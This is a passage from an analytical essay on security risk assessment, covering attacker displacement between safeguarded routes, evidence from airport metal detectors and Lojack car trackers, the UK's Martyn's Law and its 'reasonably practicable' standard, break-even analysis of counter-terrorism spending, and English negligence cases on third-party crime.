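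The attackers in the table are unusually well informed, and real ones may favour the easier route without always choosing it. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis for Homeland Security* (McGill, 2008) developed a benefit-cost method that allows for attackers who shift towards attractive targets. In a simple version of that idea, attackers divide between the routes in proportion to each route's chance of success. Safeguard A is then worth about £121,000 a year, safeguard B about £26,000 and the pair about £455,000. Each safeguard alone still costs more than it is worth and the pair still costs less than it is worth, so the pattern does not depend on attackers always finding the best route.

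### One measure at a time, or a package

Without a disproportion factor, a duty-holder who assesses the safeguards one at a time will reject both, because alone, safeguard A costs twice its benefit and safeguard B has no benefit. A duty-holder who assesses them as a package will accept both, because together they cost £400,000 and provide £500,000 of protection.

With a factor of 3, safeguard A now passes with £100,000 to spare. Once it is in place, attackers use route B, so safeguard B would reduce the loss from £500,000 to £100,000 and passes easily even without a factor. The duty-holder can therefore reach the right package one step at a time, but only by starting with safeguard A and then reassessing safeguard B. If the duty-holder rejected safeguard B at the start and never reassessed it, the site would have only safeguard A and an expected loss of £500,000 a year.

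The factor makes no difference to safeguard B alone. Its effect on safeguard A depends on how closely matched the routes are. With route B at 50 per cent, any factor above 2 is enough. At 55 per cent, safeguard A is worth only £50,000 and the factor must be above 4. At 59 per cent, it must be above 20, twice the highest of HSE's rules of thumb. If the two routes were equally easy, neither safeguard would be worth anything alone and no factor would help, although the pair would still be worth £500,000.

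A duty-holder who relies on the static estimate could still end up with both safeguards, but it would have to learn from attacks that it needs the second. It would fit safeguard A for the wrong reason, then fit safeguard B after noticing that attackers had moved to route B. At one attempt every ten years, it would wait ten years on average for the first attempt on route B, and half of such attempts succeed.

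Assessing measures as a package can also mislead, because the package can be worth its cost even if one of its measures is useless. Suppose the duty-holder adds a £50,000 camera that has no effect. The package now costs £450,000, which is still less than its benefit. To find the useless measure, the analyst should remove each one from the package in turn and see how much protection is lost. Removing safeguard A would reduce protection by £500,000 and removing safeguard B would reduce it by £400,000, so each is well worth its £200,000 cost. Removing the camera would save £50,000 without reducing protection.

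Comparing whole designs, as Menon and colleagues do, leads to the same answer if one of the designs has both safeguards. Two safeguards give only four designs to compare, but ten give 1,024, so in practice an analyst has to choose which combinations to examine. The obvious way to choose is to ask where attackers would go next after each safeguard, and to group it with the measures that close those routes. Otherwise, a duty-holder who doesn't want to pay can present the measures separately and justify refusing each one with a correct calculation.

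### What happened after the metal detectors

How much the two-route example matters depends on how often attackers switch. The best-known evidence about terrorists concerns the metal detectors that airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install in January 1973. Landes, an economist who studied American hijackings, found that they declined substantially between 1973 and 1976. An analyst who counted only hijackings would think the detectors were an excellent safeguard.

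Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the counts with a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all the series. They added intervention analysis to test whether the series shifted when each of six policies began. They found strong evidence that some kinds of attack are substitutes, so that one rises as another falls, and that others are complements, which rise and fall together. A safeguard against one kind of attack may therefore increase a second kind and reduce a third.

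Skyjackings and other hostage-taking look like substitutes. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) plots both from 1968 to 1990. In the three years after airports introduced metal detectors, skyjackings fell steeply, while kidnappings, sieges and hijackings of buses, trains and boats rose greatly. Either kind of attack can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity, so it makes sense that terrorists would switch between them. Enders found that they substituted one for the other at a rate of one to one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

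That is the strongest claim of displacement in this literature, but it concerns the number of incidents, and the ALARP calculation requires the amount of harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings, and that casualties seem to have risen as a result of the switch. If so, the detectors' benefit in lives could have been negative over that period, even though they worked at the airport. Similarly, the same article reports that as the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, terrorists attacked embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside them more often.

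The size of the effect is uncertain because a comparison of the years before and after a single date cannot easily separate the effect of the detectors from that of other changes at about that time. According to Landes's figures, hijackers convicted between 1972 and 1974 received an average sentence of almost 30 years, which could have discouraged hijackings even without detectors. Kidnappings could also have become more common for unrelated reasons. Hijackers later learned to get past the detectors, so the early fall in hijackings is a poor guide to the later benefit. Even so, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged the detectors the most successful of the four policies against terrorism that they studied.

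There is even less evidence for most other safeguards against terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven with a moderately rigorous evaluation of a programme. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such evidence, they found no recent evaluations of the airport measures introduced since 2001. A duty-holder who wants a displacement figure for barriers or bag searches is therefore unlikely to find one in research on terrorism.

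### How often ordinary crime moves

Research on ordinary crime is much larger and more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, lighting and street closures that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. In 102 evaluations, somebody had checked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence from each check was consistent with either. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

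| What might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion each appeared in about a quarter of the checks. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime a project prevented with the change in crime nearby. When crime moved elsewhere, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected site. Earlier reviews had similar findings. In Eck's 1993 review, only three of 33 studies reported substantial displacement.

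This is the main reply to the argument that safeguards only move attacks around, and it is a good reply to the claim that they always do. But the 26 per cent is a share of checks, not of crimes, so an analyst cannot use it to cut a safeguard's benefit by 26 per cent. The displacement in a given case might be 5 per cent of the crimes prevented or 90 per cent.

The balance between displacement and diffusion also depends heavily on the checks for changes of place, where diffusion was more common. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Very few checks looked for changes of method, which is how the attackers respond in the two-route example.

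Researchers also miss some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that offenders may move to places that supply no data, or to crimes that victims seldom report. The people who commit the crime may change too. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a review from a British centre for research on security threats, describes how employees at the port of Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after new security was introduced there. They could bypass the checks or supply access cards to others. Counting intruders at the fence would not have revealed their involvement.

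Moving police can create a similar problem for measurement. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government put a 24-hour police guard on every Jewish institution. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that the guards greatly reduced car theft on their own blocks but had no appreciable effect beyond a narrow area. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime* and pointed out that some of the police had come from unprotected blocks. If thefts rise on a block because it has lost its patrol, risk has moved there even though no thief has switched targets, and comparing guarded blocks with that block will exaggerate the guards' benefit.

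Much crime does not move elsewhere when it is blocked, because many offenders are not very determined. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. When the authorities closed streets and increased policing around a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to earn money. Other offenders lack the skills for a different crime or don't know the next neighbourhood. Professional criminals, addicts and people who steal for a living are more likely to carry on elsewhere. A terrorist group that has trained for months is probably more like them than like the shoplifter, so a duty-holder should hesitate to apply the average rate at which ordinary crime moves to such an attack.

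### Hidden and visible trackers

Two studies of Lojack, each in a different country, show how much a safeguard's benefit depends on what attackers can see. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. In the United States, owners chose whether to buy it and cars carried no sign of it, so thieves could not avoid the cars that had one.

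Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how the Lojack car tracker affected car theft. The data covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to the university lecture slides *Lojack*. Lojack reached different cities in different years, and the data included other factors that affect theft, such as local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crimes changed little. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997).

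The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 2 per cent of cars had a tracker five years after Lojack entered a city. The lecture slides explain how so few trackers could matter. If 3 per cent of cars have one and an illegal workshop strips 50 stolen cars a year for parts, the chance that at least one of those cars leads the police to the workshop is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 per cent. At 100 cars a year, it is 95 per cent. In Los Angeles alone, the trackers helped the police break up 53 such workshops.

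Car trackers are a very pure example of diffusion of benefit. A tracker does not make its owner's car less likely to be stolen than the car beside it, and the owner receives less than a tenth of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimate that one more tracker benefits society by up to 15 times its cost. Owners who counted only their own risk would miss nearly all of this benefit, and many would not buy a tracker.

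In Mexico, thieves could know which cars had Lojack, because Ford fitted it to all new cars of certain models in four states and its dealers advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after Lojack was introduced, allowing for trends in each state. Theft of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 cars a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without Lojack, which offset 18 per cent of the reduction. He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, perhaps because they were stealing for parts and needed a particular model.

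An earlier draft by Gonzalez-Navarro, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that almost all of the prevented thefts reappeared in nearby states, so that the programme merely moved theft from some owners to others. The draft used a different statistical model and slightly more data. The later figure deserves more weight, but the change from nearly 100 per cent to 18 per cent suggests that the amount of displacement is quite uncertain even with good records of a common crime.

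In the two-route example, an 18 per cent loss would reduce the value of safeguard A from £500,000 to £410,000, and it would still pass without any disproportion factor. It passes as long as switching cancels less than 60 per cent of the static benefit. Complete switching to route B cancels 80 per cent, so the safeguard then fails. A duty-holder who cannot estimate the displacement precisely may therefore still be able to decide by asking whether it could plausibly exceed 60 per cent. It probably could not with casual thieves, but quite possibly could with a determined group that has a good second route.

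### Whose risk counts

The measured benefit of the Mexican trackers depends on whether thefts are counted only in the states that had them or across the whole country. The four states with Lojack had 119 fewer thefts a year, but the other states had 22 more, so the country as a whole had 97 fewer. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a similar problem between nations, where terrorists may move their attacks from better-protected countries to less-protected ones.

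A duty-holder can lower its own risk in the same way, by diverting attackers to someone else. Suppose routes A and B in the example are two neighbouring sites with different owners. If the owner of site A fits a safeguard and the attackers move to site B, the expected loss at site A falls by £600,000 a year and the expected loss at site B rises from nothing to £500,000, so society gains only £100,000 a year.

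HSE's treatment of the workshop fan and its fumes suggests that the owner of site A should count the neighbour's £500,000. The comparison is imperfect because the fan determines where the fumes go, whereas the owner does not control whether an attacker chooses to attack next door. Counting the neighbour's loss is also awkward because safeguard A would then be worth £100,000 and cost £200,000. Without a disproportion factor, the owner could leave its own staff exposed on the ground that protecting them would endanger somebody else.

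If both owners consider only their own risk, they happen to do better here, and end up with the same pair of safeguards that an assessment by package would recommend. The owner of site A spends £200,000 to save £600,000. The neighbour, who now expects to lose £500,000 a year, spends £200,000 to save at least £400,000. But if each safeguard cost £300,000, both owners would still buy one, and together they would spend £600,000 on protection worth £500,000. And if the neighbour could not afford a safeguard, the attackers would stay at site B, and the £200,000 spent at site A would give society £100,000 of protection.

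Neither way of counting is reliable while each owner decides alone. No single owner is responsible for the package, so someone responsible for both sites has to assess it. Gonzalez-Navarro reaches a similar conclusion about policing, and suggests that higher levels of government should handle crimes that easily move elsewhere, such as car theft. For a duty-holder acting alone, the most honest course is probably to report both the reduction in its own risk and the estimated overall reduction, and to tell the neighbours what it plans to do before it acts.

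An AI developer can move risk in this way too. Suppose a criminal planning an attack would succeed 60 per cent of the time with help from the developer's model, the strongest on the market, and 50 per cent of the time with help from a rival's unprotected model. If the developer's safeguards make its model useless for the attack, this kind of misuse may disappear from its records, but the public's risk falls by only a sixth. If the rival's model gave only a 20 per cent chance of success, the same safeguards would remove two-thirds of the risk. Their value depends on the gap between the two models, and the rival can close that gap by releasing a better one. Switching may also be easier for an AI user, who may need only a new account, than it was for the car thieves, who had to find particular car models in another state.

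The first developer might conclude that its safeguards are hardly worth having because criminals would go elsewhere, and the rival could conclude the same about its own. Both could be right about their own safeguards assessed alone, even if the two sets together were well worth having.

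## The UK duty to protect premises from terrorism

No law specifically requires most British venues to protect the public against terrorists, so an owner, like either of those developers, can decide that its own precautions are hardly worthwhile. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will replace that choice with a duty to act "so far as is reasonably practicable". The government had to explain this phrase even though nobody can say how likely an attack on a given venue is. It left likelihood out of the calculation, did not mention gross disproportion, and took account of what the duty-holder can afford.

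### From a voluntary system to a legal duty

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The public inquiry into the attack criticised the lack of a duty on venues to identify and reduce the risk of terrorism, and in 2021 it recommended that Parliament create one. Protective security had been entirely voluntary since the early 2000s, according to the Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2023), a cost-benefit assessment of an early draft. Research in 2019 had found that organisations often gave counter-terrorism lower priority than work the law required. Parliament passed the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act in April 2025. Many people call it Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, a victim whose mother led the campaign for it.

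According to the Home Office's statutory guidance, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), the Act covers premises such as shops, hotels, theatres and hospitals if at least 200 people, including staff, can be expected to be there at once from time to time. Section 5 requires all of these premises to have procedures for evacuation, "invacuation" (moving people to a safer place inside), lockdown and communication that staff can follow when an attack begins or seems imminent. Section 6 applies only where 800 or more people can be expected. It requires measures that also make the premises harder to attack, by monitoring them, controlling movement, strengthening the building and keeping information about it away from attackers.

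| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People expected at once | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Procedures (section 5) | Required | Required |
| Measures (section 6) | Not required | Required |
| Compliance document for the regulator | Not required | Required |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | £10,000 | £18m or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Maximum daily penalty | £500 | £50,000 |

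Places of worship and most schools stay in the standard tier however large they are. Public events with controlled entry and at least 800 people have the same duties as premises in the enhanced tier.

The regulator will be the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which already licenses door staff and security guards. Its inspectors will usually give 72 hours' notice of a visit. The SIA can order a duty-holder to comply, restrict the use of larger premises, stop an event or impose a penalty. It can impose a penalty only if it is satisfied that a breach is more likely than not. Breaching the main duties is not itself a crime, but a duty-holder in the enhanced tier who ignores an order can go to prison for up to two years. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is stricter, because breaching its general duties is an offence and the burden of proof is on the accused.

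None of these duties is in force yet. In April 2026 the government brought into force only the section that allowed it to issue guidance, according to the Home Office's *Publication of statutory guidance for the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026). The government had promised venues at least 24 months to prepare. According to the National Law Review's *Martyn's Law Update*, the Home Office said in September 2026 that it did not expect the main duties to begin until spring 2027. In mid-November, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, *Martyn's Law* (2026), still gave spring 2027 without an exact date.

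### Leaving out the likelihood of attack

The Home Office assumes that an attack "might occur anywhere", so a duty-holder need not consider how likely one is at its own premises, only how far a precaution would reduce the harm if one happened. The duty-holder is therefore assessing conditional risk, the harm expected if an attack occurs. In the product formula for terrorism risk, this is P(S | A) × C, without the probability of an attack, P(A).

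Suppose a theatre could spend £50,000 on stronger doors, which would reduce the deaths in an attack from ten to five. At £2m a death, the benefit if an attack happened would be £10m. HSE's method would multiply that by the chance of an attack, which is tiny for most venues. The 2023 Home Office assessment lists 13 attacks in Britain from 2017 to 2022 and counts about 928,000 publicly accessible places. Even if every attack had been at one of these places, the average place would have had a chance of about 1 in 430,000 a year. Over 20 years, the doors would be worth about £470, and a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending at most £4,700.

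A famous arena is a more likely target than the average shop, but most venues could use this calculation to refuse nearly every protective measure. Adding the venues together would not change the result, because the cost of fitting doors everywhere grows as fast as the benefit, even though there will probably be an attack somewhere in any given year. The government tells duty-holders to ignore likelihood, which stops them from arguing that an attack will never happen at their venue and spares them from estimating a probability that intelligence analysts struggle with.

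The two sides of the balance are no longer directly comparable, because the theatre will certainly pay the £50,000 but will save £10m only if somebody attacks. To compare them directly is to assume that an attack will happen during the life of the doors. The theatre would then have to spend up to £10m on the doors, or £100m with a factor of 10, which the Home Office plainly does not intend.

A duty-holder who refuses the doors because they cost too much must therefore be assuming some likelihood of attack, even if nobody writes it down. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, refusing is right only if the chance of an attack over the life of the doors is below 1 in 200. With a factor of 10, the chance would have to be below 1 in 2,000.

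Conditional risk is enough for choosing between two measures against the same kind of attack, because the likelihood of that attack, which it leaves out, would multiply both benefits equally. If bollards and a wall both stop vehicles, the duty-holder can compare the lives each would save per pound. Choosing between bollards and bag searches is harder, because it depends on whether an attacker is more likely to bring a vehicle or a bomb, and that may depend on which measure the venue has adopted. Conditional risk also leaves out the benefit of deterring an attack and the harm done if the attack moves to another venue.

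### Proportionate or grossly disproportionate

In its glossary, the Home Office states that "Reasonably practicable means proportionate". The duty-holder should weigh what a precaution can achieve against its cost, time and difficulty. The last three are close to the sacrifices listed in *Edwards*, but the definition leaves out gross disproportion. The footnotes to the definition and to the paragraphs that apply it refer only to the Act's own objectives, and no footnote cites *Edwards*, any other court decision or HSE.

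If "proportionate" means that costs should not exceed benefits, the disproportion factor is 1. A precaution with benefits worth £20,000 would then be compulsory only if it cost £20,000 or less. Under the highest of HSE's rules of thumb, it would be compulsory at up to £200,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed a similar change for nuclear safety, but through regulations, which Parliament can debate, whereas this change appears in a glossary. The courts may not accept it, since Parliament used a phrase that judges had interpreted for more than 70 years. No court has been able to rule on it because the duty is not in force.

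The Home Office tells duty-holders to consider their financial resources, their staffing and what is "financially feasible" for the premises, whereas HSE ignores a duty-holder's ability to pay. The Home Office's approach makes sense for a village hall run by volunteers. However, an owner's lack of money does not reduce the risk to the people inside, and an attacker looking for a weak target may find one there.

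Owners will still have to comply with the 1974 Act, which prosecutors have already applied to a counter-terrorism operation. On 22 July 2005, police officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, at Stockwell Underground station in London. They had mistaken him for one of the men who had tried to bomb the city's transport the day before. Nobody was convicted of killing him, but prosecutors charged the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under section 3 of the Act, which covers duties to people other than employees. In November 2007 a jury found the office guilty, and the judge fined it £175,000 and ordered it to pay £385,000 in costs.

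The prosecution argued that poor planning and communication had endangered the public as well as de Menezes. Officers who thought he might be a suicide bomber had let him board a bus and then enter the Underground. This put the passengers at risk if he was a bomber, and exposed him to the danger of a late armed stop if he was not. The police already had a suspect, so the jury had to decide whether they had done what was reasonably practicable to manage the danger from their own operation, without estimating how likely terrorists were to attack London. That is much easier to judge than whether a theatre should buy stronger doors against an attacker who may never come.

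### The hotel and the rugby club

One of the Home Office's worked examples shows how it expects duty-holders to weigh costs. A large hotel considers blast-resistant glass to protect people from a bomb. It decides that the glass is too expensive for its budget, and plans to install it more cheaply during a wider refurbishment. Until then, it must take other steps to reduce the danger. It must also record its reasons in the document it sends to the SIA.

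The example gives no figures, so suppose that the glass would cost £500,000 now but only £100,000 if added during the refurbishment, and that it would save ten lives in a bombing. Its conditional benefit is £20m, which is 40 times the higher price, so conditional risk alone cannot justify waiting. If the chance of a bombing is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected benefit over 20 years is £40,000. With a factor of 10, the hotel would have to spend up to £400,000, so it could refuse the glass now but not during the refurbishment, as in the example. With a factor of 1, it could refuse the glass even during the refurbishment.

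Waiting is also easy to defend on these numbers, because if the refurbishment is five years away, the hotel gives up £10,000 of protection to save £400,000. The Home Office's decision is therefore reasonable, but HSE would reject the stated reason, the hotel's budget. A hotel with a larger budget would have the same case for waiting.

The other example is a community rugby club whose matches usually attract about 500 people. A few games against local rivals bring in more than 800, which puts the club in the enhanced tier. Spectators queue at the end of a straight approach road, where a driver could run them down. Fixed bollards would cost many thousands of pounds and require a substantial loan, so the club rejects them. Instead, it moves the match-day entrance to the back of the ground, where one removable bollard can close the service road.

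This decision would probably pass the older test. If the removable bollard protects the queue nearly as well, the fixed ones would cost much more for little extra safety, even for a wealthy club. The club would still need to check that people do not gather in the old place after the match and that somebody puts the bollard in.

### Planning for attackers who adapt

The Home Office leaves out the likelihood of attack but pays close attention to how attackers behave. Under a church's fire plan, for example, people gather at an outdoor assembly point. They are safe from the fire there, but a terrorist might have a second attack waiting, so under the church's terrorism plan they scatter in several directions. Security patrols should normally be unpredictable. Duty-holders should keep their compliance documents secure, because an attacker could use them to plan an attack.

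The measures must also work together, as in the two-route example. The Home Office points out that searching bags at the main entrance is of little use if people can enter through another door unchecked.

The advice on procedures deals differently with uncertainty about the method of attack. In one example, a bar writes a separate evacuation plan for each kind of attack. During a practice, the staff cannot tell which attack they are facing and lose time choosing a plan, so the bar switches to a single plan that depends only on where the danger is. An attacker cannot defeat that plan just by bringing an unexpected weapon, though one who knows the exits might still defeat it by choosing where to stand.

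Protection against attackers can stop working without visible wear, so premises in the enhanced tier must keep their section 6 measures under review. The Home Office warns that methods of attack will continue to evolve, and it directs duty-holders to police and government websites for current advice. It suggests a yearly review as one possibility. It also lists changes to the building, its use or the size of the crowd as reasons to revise the compliance document, and a fire inspector would ask about the same changes. Elsewhere it adds changes in the premises' vulnerability, which would include a new way of getting past the barriers. But a venue that reviews its measures only once a year could spend most of that year relying on a barrier that attackers already knew how to get past.

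Review is only strongly recommended for section 5 procedures. This distinction is strange, since a lockdown plan can become outdated as easily as a camera system.

### How many attacks a measure must prevent

Break-even analysis offers a way to bring likelihood back without predicting it. Instead of estimating how many attacks a measure will prevent, the analyst calculates how many it would have to prevent to repay its cost, then asks whether that number is believable:

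Attacks to prevent each year = yearly cost ÷ loss from one attack.

If airport scanners cost $1.2bn a year and the loss of an airliner would cost society $10bn, the scanners must prevent about one such loss every eight years to justify their cost. An official who thinks this plausible can support the scanners without giving an exact probability of attack. If a measure only reduces the harm from attacks, the analyst divides its annual cost by the harm it prevents in each attack.

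The best-known use of the method is in *Terror, Security, and Money*, by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2011). They estimated that the United States had spent over $1 trillion more on domestic security in the decade after 11 September 2001 than it would have if spending had stayed at earlier levels. That total includes indirect costs such as delays to airline passengers. They argued that officials had concentrated on how terrible an attack would be and largely ignored how likely it was and how far their measures reduced the risk. When a railway company complained that new security rules took no account of the low probability of an attack on a rail car, the responsible agency replied that it had not tried to quantify the benefits because "risk is dynamic".

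Their main break-even calculation assumed that about $75bn a year of extra public spending cut the risk by 45 per cent, and that an attack would cause $100m in losses, roughly what a successful car bomb in New York's Times Square might have cost. The spending would pay for itself only if there would otherwise be about 1,667 such attacks a year ($75bn ÷ (0.45 × $100m)), or more than four a day.

The result depends heavily on how much damage each attack does. At $100bn each, the same spending would break even at fewer than two attacks a year. The 1,667 includes attacks that the spending deters, which nobody can observe. But deterrence cannot plausibly account for the gap between 1,667 and the number of attacks observed, because the United States spent much less before 2001 and had nothing like four car bombs a day. A disproportion factor of 10 would reduce the required number to about 167 a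 year, which is still far more than the country has ever experienced.

By these standards, the British guidance repeats the American mistake, because it tells duty-holders to consider consequences and ignore likelihood. The government's best defence is that somebody else already considered likelihood when deciding which premises should have a duty and how demanding to make it. That makes the government's assessment of costs and benefits more important than it would be for an ordinary safety law.

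### What the government counted

The 2023 Home Office assessment covered a draft of the law with a lower threshold of 100 people. It estimated the cost over ten years at £2.74bn, within a range of £1.1bn to £6.3bn. This came to £2,160 for each standard premises and £82,325 for each enhanced one. The benefits it expressed in money were only £18.4m, less than one per cent of the cost, and came from the ordinary crime that new cameras and guards would prevent, not from preventing terrorism.

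The assessment did not put a monetary value on the main benefits, which were fewer deaths in attacks and less public fear. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that reviews such assessments, rated it red, meaning not fit for purpose. A cost nearly 150 times the benefit would fail any version of the ALARP test, but this ratio does not establish failure because it omits the main benefits.

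A rough break-even analysis can compare the duty's cost with the value of the lives it might save. The central cost estimate minus the crime benefit is about £317m a year when spread over ten years at the Home Office's discount rate. The 13 attacks listed in the assessment killed 42 people in six years, not counting attackers. At £2m per death, preventing all of these deaths would have been worth £14m a year. Even multiplied by 10, that benefit alone could not justify the cost.

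The Home Office put the total impact of a single attack at tens to hundreds of millions of pounds. At £100m an attack, the law would have to prevent about three attacks a year to break even, more than the two or so that happened. But it would mostly reduce the harm from attacks rather than prevent them. If it cut the harm by a fifth, it would break even at about 16 attacks a year, or 1.6 with a disproportion factor of 10. On these figures, whether the law is worth its cost depends on whether gross disproportion applies, which the glossary leaves out.

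The assessment also cites a much broader estimate by RAND Europe, a policy institute, which put the direct and indirect cost of terrorism in the UK from 2004 to 2016 at £43.7bn, or about £3.4bn a year. On that estimate, the law would have to reduce the cost by only about 9 per cent. But much terrorism happens in places the Act does not cover, such as streets and trains, and it is hard to know how much lost economic activity a lockdown plan at a restaurant would restore.

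The 2024 Bill that became the Act raised the lower threshold to 200 people and required less of smaller premises. The Home Office's assessment of the Bill estimated an average cost of about £330 a year for a standard premises and a little over £5,000 for an enhanced one. The benefits against terrorism remained uncertain. If an enhanced venue's measures would save five lives in an attack, a simple comparison of costs and benefits justifies spending £5,000 a year only if the yearly chance of attack is at least 1 in 2,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, that threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The chance of attack at a national arena might well exceed either figure, but at the rugby club it probably would not exceed even the lower one.

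### Vagueness and burden

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee examined the draft in 2023. It was worried about the burden on small businesses and volunteers, and saw little evidence that the law would make small venues safer. The government's response included raising the threshold. According to the Home Office guidance, section 5 does not require anyone to alter a building, buy equipment or pay for training, although physical changes may sometimes be reasonably practicable. In one example, the people running a village hall turn down a course that costs thousands of pounds and have a senior volunteer explain the lockdown plan instead. The government intends owners to be able to comply without hiring consultants, according to the Home Office's *Martyn's Law guidance published to help businesses*.

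The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Organisations consulted on the guidance asked the Home Office for more examples because so many of the concepts were new, and it added them. But the examples contain hardly any costs and no estimates of lives saved. Some terms are also deliberately open. For instance, venues must consider their "immediate vicinity", which has no fixed distance. The Home Office replies that every site is different, so a single rule would not suit them all. A uniform published standard would also help attackers. Neither point helps an owner decide whether £20,000 is too much to spend on bollards.

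Many owners still do not know whether the Act applies to them, according to Mondaq's *Martyn's Law*, a legal update from September 2026. The SIA is preparing an online tool to help them find out, along with templates for recording their plans. It has also arranged a second round of trial inspections for autumn 2026.

The government's answers to the two complaints are also in tension. Taking a venue's resources into account lightens the duty for poor venues, but it means two similar buildings can have different legal limits, so neither owner can safely copy the other. HSE avoided much of this problem by relying on relevant good practice. The SIA could agree similar standards with theatres or sports grounds, but it would have to revise them as attackers adapted.

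## Reasonable care against crimes committed by others

If a venue's precautions fail and an attacker hurts somebody, the injured person may sue the owner for negligence. Courts were deciding claims about other people's crimes long before the 2025 Act. They ask separately whether the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime, and what care that duty required and whether the defendant fell short of it (breach). The reasonable-practicability test merges these questions, because a statute has already imposed the duty and the parties can argue only about how much the duty-holder should have done. No such statute covers an AI developer whose customer commits a crime, so the developer can argue that it had no duty.

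### When somebody must guard against another person's crime

People generally have no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes. The best-known exception in English law comes from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers were on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour with a party of trainees in their charge from a borstal, a prison for young offenders. After the officers went to bed, seven trainees escaped, boarded a yacht and ran it into another one. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the officers could owe a duty of care to the owner of the yacht that was hit.

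Lord Reid said that if the harm depends on another person's choice, that choice must have been "something very likely to happen". It was not enough for the crime to be foreseeable. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, he pointed out, but nobody would call the prize a probable result. He relied partly on an 1889 Scottish case in which a promoter had advertised that a balloon would land near some farmland. The crowd broke into a field to see it and trampled the crops. The court let the farmers' claim against the promoter go ahead because nothing else could have been expected of a crowd.

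Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found it startling that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood, and noted that he relied on only two of the many cases about intervening acts. An earlier English case is also hard to square with the stricter test. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole her jewellery. A burglary during one shopping trip was not very likely, but the decorator was still liable because theft was what he should have locked the door to prevent.

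The House of Lords returned to the problem in *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987). Littlewoods, a retailer, had taken over a disused cinema in Dunfermline and planned to replace it with a supermarket. Five weeks later, intruders set the cinema on fire, and the fire badly damaged a café and left a church beyond repair. Local people had seen youths getting into the building but had told neither Littlewoods nor the police.

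All five judges rejected the claims, but not all for the same reason. Lord Brandon decided that Littlewoods had no specific duty to keep vandals out, because without those reports it could not reasonably have foreseen a fire. Lord Griffiths started from an established duty to keep the building from endangering its neighbours and asked what that duty required. He said that only a 24-hour guard on the site would probably have prevented the fire, and that even this was uncertain given the "determination and ingenuity of young vandals". In his view, requiring guards at every empty building would be an intolerable burden.

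Lord Griffiths also distrusted the claimants' argument, which strung together a series of foreseeable possibilities until a fire looked probable. A risk analyst would make the same objection, because if each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is about 3 per cent.

Later English courts have mostly followed Lord Goff's account, in which there is no general duty to prevent others from doing harm. But a duty can arise from the defendant's relationship with the victim, as the decorator had, or from control over the wrongdoer, as the borstal officers had. It can also arise if the defendant creates a danger that others may foreseeably set off, or knows that trespassers are creating a fire risk on its property. According to an Estates Gazette law report, the Court of Appeal decided that a general duty to avoid giving third parties the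 means to commit a tort would be too wide, although such a duty might exist in some circumstances.

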